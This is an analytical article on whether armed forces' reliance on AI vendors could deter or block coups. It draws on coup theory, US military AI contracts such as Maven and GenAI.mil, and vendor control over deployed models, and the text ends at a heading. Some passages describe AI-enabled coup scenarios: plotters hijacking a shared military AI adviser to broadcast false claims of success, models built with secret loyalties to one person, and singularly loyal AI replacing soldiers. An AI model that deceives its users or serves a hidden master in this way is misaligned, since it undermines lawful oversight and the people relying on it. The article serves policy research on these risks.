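# Dependence of armed forces on civilian AI vendors as a restraint on military seizures of power

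## What is the argument, and which seizures of power does it cover?

Armed forces buy much of their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, which often continue to run or update it after the sale. Some people see this as a safeguard against military seizures of power. According to this "dependence argument", officers could not seize power with AI unless the companies that supply it kept cooperating, and the companies could refuse. The argument belongs to an old field of study, the relations between soldiers and civilian governments, whose central problem is how a state can arm some of its members without falling under their control.

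The argument depends on a few facts about how AI works and how firms supply it. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas older software follows rules that engineers write. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its output is good enough. The weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Those computers, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, are called compute. Training a model takes far more compute than answering one question with it, but running a model that does the work of thousands of people at once also takes a great deal. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

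A vendor is a private firm that supplies AI models, compute, software or support to armed forces. It can deliver a model as a live service, where the weights stay on computers outside the customer's control and the service works only while the vendor keeps it running. Or it can hand over a stored model, a copy of the weights that the armed forces hold and run themselves. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

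### Five premises

The dependence argument needs five premises, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The faction needs advanced AI to take power or to hold it. This fails if soldiers, vehicles and a radio transmitter are enough, because the vendors then have nothing to withhold that matters.
2. The AI comes from outside firms. This fails if the armed forces build their own models, or if the systems that count in a coup run on older software that the forces already own outright.
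3. The firms can withhold it in time. A firm needs a technical means of cutting the faction off, must notice that a coup is under way, and has to act before the struggle is over. A stored model on a military computer defeats the premise, and so does a coup that ends before the firm's lawyers have met.
4. The firms would withhold it. Sympathy with the plotters, fear of them, money, or an order that looks lawful could each defeat this. So could an accomplice inside the firm.
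5. No substitute is at hand. A stored copy, an open-weight model or a rival vendor would defeat this. The substitute need not match the frontier model. It only has to be good enough for the job.

The full conclusion requires all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, should give all five together only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the power of five). In practice the premises tend to hold or fail together, and a weaker version of the argument could still hold if some of them are false. Dependence could deter or delay a coup that it could not prevent. A faction that expects to lose its best tools halfway through may hesitate to begin, and a substitute that takes weeks to install may arrive after loyal troops have recovered.

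### Officers against the government, and leaders who use the forces

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings, intimidate possible opponents and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, sometimes called a self-coup, a sitting head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another until the old legal order is gone. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

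The dependence argument is most plausible against a military faction, meaning a group of officers who act against the lawful civilian government. These officers have no lawful authority over a vendor, because its contract is with the state. No court will enforce their orders, and a firm that cuts them off has the government's support. A sitting leader who uses the armed forces to stay in power is in a much stronger position, because he can use the state's ordinary legal powers.

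Two episodes in 2026 illustrate what that machinery can do. In February the US Department of Defense threatened to designate the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a legal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) reports that the threat followed a dispute over military use of the company's Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. In response, the company shut them off for everyone until the controls ended on June 30, according to political scientist Seva Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Neither episode was related to a coup, but a leader determined to stay in office could use the same legal powers, which a colonel would not have.

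The leader also has an advantage inside the armed forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the fullest treatment of the subject, that the head of state is often the formal head of the military and so has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI systems follow his commands. Davidson told Filan that under current law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. A general who asked a vendor for machines that would obey him personally would reveal his intent to seize power.

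The distinction between the two cases is less clear before and after a coup. Beforehand, the plotters are serving officers with valid accounts, contracts and security clearances, and they look like ordinary customers to the vendor. After a successful coup, the faction is in practice the government. It can appoint ministers, issue decrees and start to use its predecessor's powers over firms, at least those within the country's borders. Officers therefore have the least power over vendors during the coup and for some time afterwards.

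The argument does not cover a third kind of plotter, the leader of an AI company. Davidson and colleagues count such leaders among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, possibly through secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone puts into a model during development so that it serves a particular person. Military dependence on vendors would give these leaders access to the armed forces.

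### Planning and the first hours

A coup passes through stages of very different length, and AI could add something different at each.

Planning a seizure of power usually takes weeks or months, as plotters sound out colleagues, study who guards what, and draft an announcement. Advanced AI could help with strategy, propaganda, legal pretexts and cyber attacks, and cyber attacks are the closest to practical use. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that a model like Claude Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption at a chosen moment. Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Needing fewer skilled accomplices also means fewer people who might reveal the plot. The argument is based on what the model can do, and the post cites no plot that used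 such a model.

At this stage a vendor has plenty of time but little evidence. Davidson and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise coup-related misuse within a single session, since a pattern may emerge only over many. They also warn that searching a system for flaws to attack looks much like searching it for flaws to repair. Officers whose job includes cyber operations could easily explain either kind of search as part of their work.

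The first hours decide whether a coup succeeds, and the best-known account of why does not involve AI. About half of all coup attempts fail, and Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* tries to explain which ones, drawing on 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, describes two older theories that Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the other as a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side. Officers whom Singh interviewed in Ghana mostly told him that they had backed whoever they thought was going to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

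Singh therefore models a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from the book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who wakes to news of a coup doesn't want to fire on his own countrymen or end up on the losing side. If the penalty for guessing wrong is the same either way, he should join as soon as he thinks the coup more likely than not to succeed, whatever he thinks of its leaders. Every other officer is making the same calculation and watching the rest. The two stable outcomes are that everyone expects the government to survive and so defends it, or that everyone expects it to fall and so lets it fall.

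The plotters must shift the whole army from the first expectation to the second before its members can confer. Seizing a broadcasting station helps them do this. According to Singh, they should use the broadcast to insist that they have already won and spend little time on the justice of their cause. In another method from the book, which Davidson described to Filan, the plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for consent.

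High rank helps coup plotters a great deal, because a general's claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a captain's. The number of troops matters less. Davidson and colleagues cite successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. A stronger force can also fail. In Singh's reading of the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people persuaded the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt their own troops and called off the attack on the parliament.

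Every coup in Singh's data took place before 2001, long before anyone sold an army a frontier model. The premise that a faction needs advanced AI is false for a coup of this kind. Even if vendors cut off every service on the night of the coup, officers would still listen to the radio and try to guess what the next garrison would do.

Recent coup attempts have been decided just as quickly. According to a government statement reported by ThePrint, soldiers in Benin tried to seize President Patrice Talon at his residence on 7 December 2025, clashed with his guard and held the state television station for a time, then retreated to a military base, where loyal soldiers surrounded them and air strikes hit them. *Benin's armed forces foil coup attempt* (Hougland, 2025) reports that loyalists regained control within hours. Neighbouring Nigeria had sent aircraft and troops. A source close to Talon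 dismissed the plotters as a "small group of people who only control the television" (EWN, *Calm returns to Cotonou with Beninese coup plotters on the run*, 2025). This broadly fits Singh's theory that a broadcast works only if other officers find it credible, since Talon was still free and giving orders.

Niger's mutiny of August 2026 lasted nearly 24 hours. AP (2026) reported that young soldiers took officers hostage at an airport base in the capital, and that loyal troops put down the mutiny with ground and air support from Russia's Africa Corps. The mutineers rose against a military junta rather than a civilian government, but their revolt still shows how little time an outsider has. A vendor that wanted to intervene in either case would have had a day at most to learn of the events, work out who was who and act. If both sides used the same service, it would also have had to find a way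 to cut off the mutineers without cutting off the loyalists.

Orbach criticizes Singh's theory because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and because beliefs and civilians sometimes do matter. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels until the emperor ordered his generals to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan still reached the nation through an aide's iPhone. Orbach concludes that with so many channels of communication, neither side can silence the other and both must compete to be believed.

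AI could therefore play a part even in an otherwise conventional coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most personnel consult the same AI adviser. A handful of officers hack into it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. The adviser replaces the radio station and works better, because it reaches each officer privately and he is used to trusting it. The plotters never ask the vendor for anything. They exploit the army's reliance on a single product, so dependence helps them. The scenario does assume that the army relies on one system for information, and rival channels could contradict the false message, as they did in Turkey.

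### Consolidation and long rule

A faction that survives the first days of a coup has to govern. Consolidating power takes weeks or months and depends on people who took no part in the coup, such as police, clerks, engineers, and those who run ports and banks. Davidson mentioned to Filan a case in Ghana in which discontent became so widespread that the military handed power back to a more democratic government. AI could help new rulers consolidate power by taking on surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the search for opponents.

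The same AI tools can also help a ruler stay in power for years. The Carnegie Endowment's report *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) lists scale, speed and efficiency as AI's advantages for authoritarian leaders, and adds that activists gain tools from it too. One advantage is closer control over a ruler's own staff. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy, and expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to root them out. Gunitsky cites a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments disliked it so much that they began to roll it back in 2019.

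Surveillance of this sort has limits that better software does not remove. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a dilemma in setting the threshold for an alarm. A low threshold flags many harmless people and creates new enemies, while a high one lets real threats through. In a country of ten million, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means 100,000 innocent suspects. The regime also still needs people to make the arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who carry out a regime's coercion can shirk, defect or disobey, however much the regime can see.

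These two stages both strengthen and weaken the dependence argument. A vendor now has months to notice what is happening and stop its updates, support or compute, but the faction also has months to find a replacement. Much of this work doesn't require a frontier model either, since Zero Trust was catching officials before today's general-purpose models existed.

### AI that replaces soldiers and officials

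All of this assumes that people still do the work and AI helps them. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when AI replaces those people. They note that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce. People in those jobs can refuse, and their reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a check on power throughout history. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their consent. Developers could train a system to be "singularly loyal", meaning that it follows one person or a small group, who would not need to earn or pay for its loyalty.

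A leader would need only part of an army to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stood aside, and Davidson suggested to Filan that 10 per cent of military AI systems might suffice if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Much of Singh's account would no longer apply, since officers hesitate and watch each other because each is free to choose a side. Machines with fixed loyalties could not choose, so a leader who controlled enough of them would have fewer people to persuade. After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, since the new rulers could use AI to replace the strikers and even their own supporters.

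The usual explanation for why a state would build such a force is competition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will come to see AI as faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to adopt it will look irresponsible. It also notes that human control helped avert nuclear war, which sometimes required disobedience, and raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely and that a dictator with robot police could suppress any uprising.

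The argument depends on demanding assumptions about AI capabilities. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" before it notably raised the risk of coups. These included systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and cyber attack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI has advanced a long way since then, especially in software, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robots able to match people at all physical tasks still require significant technical progress.

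Replacing people with AI also takes a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, that company could run between one million and ten billion artificial workers. A faction with a thousandth of that compute could run between one thousand and ten million. The range is too wide for a forecast, but it shows that officers who wanted to replace a ministry or an army staff would need more than a copy of the model's weights. They would also need data centres on a scale that private firms mostly own and operate.

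Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubt that rulers can escape their dependence on people in this way. They made their case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, and Gunitsky summarised and extended it in his own essay. They accept that AI is attractive to dictators, who have always had to choose between capable subordinates who may turn on them and loyal ones who govern badly. AI seems to offer competence without ambition. But AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. He therefore replaces many unreliable subordinates with a few whom he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman imperial guard that came to install and depose emperors. Such engineers could delay an alert by a few hours or degrade a camera feed while a challenger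 marched on the capital.

Some evidence suggests that rulers already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferment from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. These concessions suggest that the government could not easily replace them, but they applied to IT workers in general, not specifically to people who would maintain an automated army.

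Gunitsky then argues that most autocracies cannot build frontier systems and will have to rent them, so their praetorians will be foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle, both American, are to operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi on which the United Arab Emirates has staked much of its AI programme. This is close to the dependence argument, with the hold over the ruler passing partly to the vendor and partly to the vendor's government. But Gunitsky also notes that foreign guards are the oldest protection against coups, because they have no local following. Examples range from the Varangians of Byzantium to the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for in 2011. A ruler might prefer a foreign vendor to his own generals for the same reason.

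The disagreement is largely about whether AI can maintain itself. Gunitsky limits his claim to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that systems would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that can carry out AI research, which would make most of the people who keep a regime's AI running redundant. As long as those people are needed, vendors and their engineers have something close to a veto over a regime that runs on AI. If they are no longer needed, a vendor's only leverage is whatever control it keeps over model weights and compute.

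The dependence argument is therefore strongest where AI replaces people whose consent a plotter would otherwise need. In those cases the faction does need AI, and will need it for as long as the regime lasts, which gives a vendor time to act. However, armed robots already in the field would probably run on stored models, and a coup that used them could be over in a night. A faction that survives its first months also gains a government's legal powers over firms, so if a vendor waits to see how events turn out, refusing may have become illegal.

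## What do armed forces get from outside AI vendors?

The second premise of the dependence argument is that the AI a faction would need comes from outside firms. The United States is the best place to check this, because contracts, budget papers and officials' statements show a good deal about who supplies what. An American command that uses AI typically pays for a model, computing capacity to run it, a platform that connects it to military data, and new versions and the engineers who keep everything working. These come from different firms on different terms, and losing some of them would affect a command much sooner than losing others.

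### Models

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the firms would develop "agentic" systems, which carry out a task in several steps instead of answering a single question. The department did not specify the missions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) gave more detail in September 2026, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the legible parts show that the four firms agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of tools that now run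 on classified networks.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on those networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Palantir, a data-analysis company that builds much of the military's AI software, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to them. Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported in March 2026 that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He could not simply turn on other models, because connecting anything to a classified system takes a lot of work.

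DW reported that after its break with Anthropic, the department signed agreements for its classified networks in May 2026 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had already moved to other vendors. A model vendor acting alone can therefore do much less damage than Anthropic could have in 2025. Several competitors would have to refuse at the same time to deprive the forces of frontier models.

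Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. All three run in cloud environments cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon pays for access to the models, which the firms own.

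The portal spread quickly. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said the number was roughly 80,000 when the current administration took office, and that they used "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The department's chief AI officer gave a higher figure that week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

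User counts are weak evidence of how much work depends on the portal, and some users describe a fairly basic tool. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect other software to the models, use agents or get help inside the email inbox. Others may have had agents, since Harper mentions that staff had created 100,000 of them on the portal by the spring. Another official had told subordinates to put every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn, but such an order creates a habit of using AI rather than a need for it.

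If every vendor on GenAI.mil withdrew on the same day, the chat windows would stop working immediately. Staff would lose help with planning documents, policy papers, logistics, travel forms and similar office work. They did all of this without the portal until December 2025, so the work would continue, but more slowly.

Armed forces could lose a vendor's service faster than they could replace it. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived eight weeks late, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker 2026) describes as months of security testing. This happened even though OpenAI was willing, the government fully supported it, and the network was unclassified. Officers who lost their models during a coup would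 have to use whatever the forces had already installed.

### Cloud computing

AI models run in data centres, and three of the companies that signed the May agreements, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also the largest American cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage in their own data centres. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), which is critical of the arrangement, says the military is "by and large renting access" to commercial AI. It argues that in some cases the military has become too reliant on a single vendor to switch to something better or safer. Its example is the Navy's custom cloud, which cannot leave Microsoft's Azure service without a rebuild.

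A cloud firm could do broader damage than a model firm. Another model can often take over the work of one that disappears, but a customer that loses its cloud also loses the files and ordinary software on the same machines. Anything that ran only there would stop immediately, and rebuilding it elsewhere would probably take many months. Classified work is different because many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. The computers have to be inside the network, and a firm's power over them depends on who operates them.

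The department also has little computing power to spare. At a September conference covered by Harper, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that AI was going into everything and that this scared him: "We don't have the capacity." He said the shortage affected the whole industry and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job. Mazol promised to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks. The department can do both, but this will leave little computing power for anyone who wants to run thousands of extra copies of a model at short notice.

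### The Maven Smart System

The armed forces' most important AI purchase is the Maven Smart System, software that connects models to military data and to the people who act on it (an "integrator platform"). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to soldiers. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development.

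Maven puts many kinds of information on one map. The version that US Central Command used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video from drones or satellites. When the user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models such as Claude, which were added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

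The platform saves a great deal of labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war and may overstate the saving, but it would still be large even if the true figure were several times smaller.

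Palantir supplies the US military's Maven platform, and Anthropic supplies Claude, the language model added to it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites an intelligence official's figures for how many targets the forces could process in a day. Computer vision raised the number from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, Maven could have kept up with the average day of that campaign without any language model, although the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have strained it. Without Claude, analysts would have worked more slowly, but without Maven they would have had to return to a patchwork of older systems.

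Those older systems are disappearing. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Each one the forces retire leaves them with less to fall back on. Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. The platform had a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

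The U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir in July 2025. Two months later, the U.S. Marine Corps announced in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) that it had bought a Maven licence for all Marines, down to tactical units. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that an expansion took effect in October 2026. By March 2026, every combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region, was using Maven. A memo from that month makes Maven a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

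Palantir says its software works with models from many firms. The move away from Claude supports this, since Michael said Maven completed it months before September. Nobody has tried keeping the models and replacing Palantir, which would be much harder because the new supplier would have to reconnect every data source and retrain every user. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, asks whether the Pentagon has the data it would need to monitor proprietary systems like these properly. If the Pentagon can't fully inspect them, it will also find them hard to copy.

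### New versions and engineers

Vendors also keep supplying better models. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and that relying on one firm would have been a mistake even without a quarrel, because that firm might have fallen behind. Under the information-sharing terms of the 2025 contracts, which The Intercept published, the department may give the firms test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for future AI. In return, the firms advise on strategy, present what their newest models can do, and forecast the risks of the next ones.

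When a vendor withholds a new version of a model, the existing one keeps working, so this form of withdrawal is nearly useless against a coup that lasts one night.

Armed forces also rely on vendors' engineers, and would feel their loss within weeks. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the US military, including at combatant commands and at headquarters in a theatre of war, and help government staff install and use the system. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the documents show the labs to be far more closely integrated into the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. If these engineers walked out, the software would not fail immediately, but faults would go unrepaired, new connections would go unbuilt, and the damage would accumulate.

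The engineers may also be the only employees of the vendor who can see what a command is doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. A company that cannot tell whether it took part in a particular strike is unlikely to detect a conspiracy from its own offices, though an engineer working alongside the officers might. That engineer might still be unable or unwilling to report it, because the officers control the doors and telephones on the guarded base and the engineer may have come to think of them as colleagues.

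The OpenAI papers contain a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The published xAI and Google papers have no such section, but this difference proves little because the government has not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks. Two of the documents also include a term under which OpenAI would minimise how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such term.

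### How much of the force works without vendors

The examples so far all involve people working at screens. Jake Steckler, who wrote the Carnegie study, is a former Army aviation officer who once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), he writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft and tanks. Steckler says that people generally operate this equipment, guards protect it, and it isn't connected to the internet.

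Steckler was arguing against the idea that a rogue AI could defeat an army, and he does not discuss coups. His evidence still applies, because a helicopter that hostile software cannot ground will also fly after a vendor cancels a subscription. But he writes from the perspective of a company commander, and dependence on vendors is greatest several levels higher, in the headquarters that plan and supply operations. A company can fly for a few days on the fuel and spare parts it has, but over a long campaign it relies on logistics staff, who now do some of their work on Maven.

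Drones are the equipment most likely to depend on AI. Most of those in the field are "largely pilot-operated", Steckler writes, and their AI does one job, such as recognising a vehicle or holding a course after the radio link fails. His Carnegie study gives examples from Ukraine, where a firm sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. AI-assisted navigation there has raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It uses a small model that runs on a chip inside the drone and doesn't need a live service. Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

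Drones are becoming less dependent on pilots, however. The Carnegie study stated that every unmanned system still needed at least one pilot, but The Intercept cites a New York Times report from two weeks later, in late August 2026, on the use of fully autonomous drones. Steckler himself expects the main technical problems to be solved soon for larger aircraft, such as the robotic wingman that Anduril is building for fighter jets, because they can carry more sensors and computing power than a small drone.

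The Carnegie study describes eight kinds of barrier that slow adoption even when the technology works, including military culture, procurement rules, factory capacity, testing and the time that human commanders need to approve an action. A programme called Replicator, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered hundreds. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. The same person wrote both studies, so they are not independent sources, but an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, similarly warns that without more investment in policy, workforce and infrastructure, adoption will stay confined to a handful of offices.

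Spending is a rough measure of how much the US military relies on AI companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine notable AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Steckler puts total US defence appropriations for 2026 at about $1 trillion, so the nine firms' share is well under 1 per cent. Other technology firms also sell to the Pentagon, and a cheap licence can be hard to replace, but the small share suggests that the military does not yet depend on AI companies for most of what it does.

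It could happen faster than the peacetime record suggests. Steckler expects a major war against an equal opponent to remove most of the barriers, because it would bring political support and money, and commanders would accept more risk.

### What a faction would need

American forces now depend on AI vendors for fast targeting, for combining intelligence from many sources, and increasingly for logistics and office work. They can move infantry, fly helicopters, guard a gate and broadcast an announcement without these vendors, and those tasks are most of what a traditional coup requires.

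Maven could still help the plotters of such a coup. It shows commanders where friendly forces are and what they can do, so plotters could use it to find loyal units near the capital. But its users share a live map, so loyal commanders could also watch the plotters' units move. If Palantir cut off everyone, the government might suffer more than the plotters. A few hundred soldiers with a plan can manage with radios and paper maps, while the government has to find out what is happening and coordinate a response across a whole country.

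Maven would matter more while a faction consolidated its power. It already holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and tools to analyze it, and the new rulers' engineers could not quickly rebuild it. Palantir would then have more power over them than any maker of frontier models, because the armed forces now have several such models to choose from but only one system like Maven.

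## What can a vendor control after it has delivered a model?

The third premise of the dependence argument is that a vendor can cut off a faction in time. Palantir's position in Maven, or Anthropic's as the maker of Claude, matters in a coup only if this is true. Whether it is true depends mostly on where the model's weights are stored and who operates the computers it runs on. A maker can have nearly full control over a model or none, depending on how the customer installs it.

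### Three places to run a model

Most AI users reach a model through a live service hosted by its vendor. The vendor can cut off access at any moment by closing an account or taking the model offline, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had released them little more than a week earlier, according to Masnick (2026).

Anthropic cut off every customer, not only the foreign nationals whom the export controls covered, apparently because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction can hurt defenders and slow the repair of software flaws. A host that wanted to stop a coup would find it even harder to sort users, because plotters and loyal officers work for the same employer and hold the same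 kind of account.

A host can also change a model while people are using it. Masnick describes a guardrail on Fable 5 that moved users to an older model if they seemed to be planning something harmful. Hosts can monitor use as well. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes safeguards on the commercial version of Claude that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A large customer may negotiate limits on what the host may read, but the host still has the technical means to read more.

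Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies a copy of the model, and other firms run it on cloud computers cleared for government work. Anthropic then cannot shut the model off, but the cloud firm can, because it runs the machines. An integrator such as Palantir could also disconnect the model from the data that makes it useful. Anyone who relies on vendors to stop a coup under this arrangement is therefore relying on the cloud firm and the integrator, not the model's maker. Some firms both make and host models. Google, for example, could shut off any of its own models that ran in its own data centres.

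A vendor has less control over a copy on an air-gapped network. Because the network has no outside connection, the vendor cannot send the model commands or receive records of its use, and someone has to bring each new version in. Only people with access to the building or to an account on the network can turn the model off. A few of them may work for a cloud firm or an integrator, but in a coup they would be on a guarded base, possibly among the plotters.

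| Where the model runs | Can its vendor switch it off? | Can its vendor change it? | Can its vendor see what it is used for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's own servers | Yes, immediately | Yes, at any time | Yes, unless the contract limits it |
| In a government cloud run by another firm | No, but the cloud firm could | Only by offering a new version, which the customer can decline | No, though the cloud firm or integrator might see some of it |
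| On an air-gapped network | No; only people inside can | Only by offering a new version, which someone must bring in | No |

A single vendor's models can run in all of these places at once. If a firm closed every account on its own servers, the copies in government clouds and on secret networks would keep working. Officers with security clearances are also most likely to use those copies for serious military work.

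### The court record on Claude

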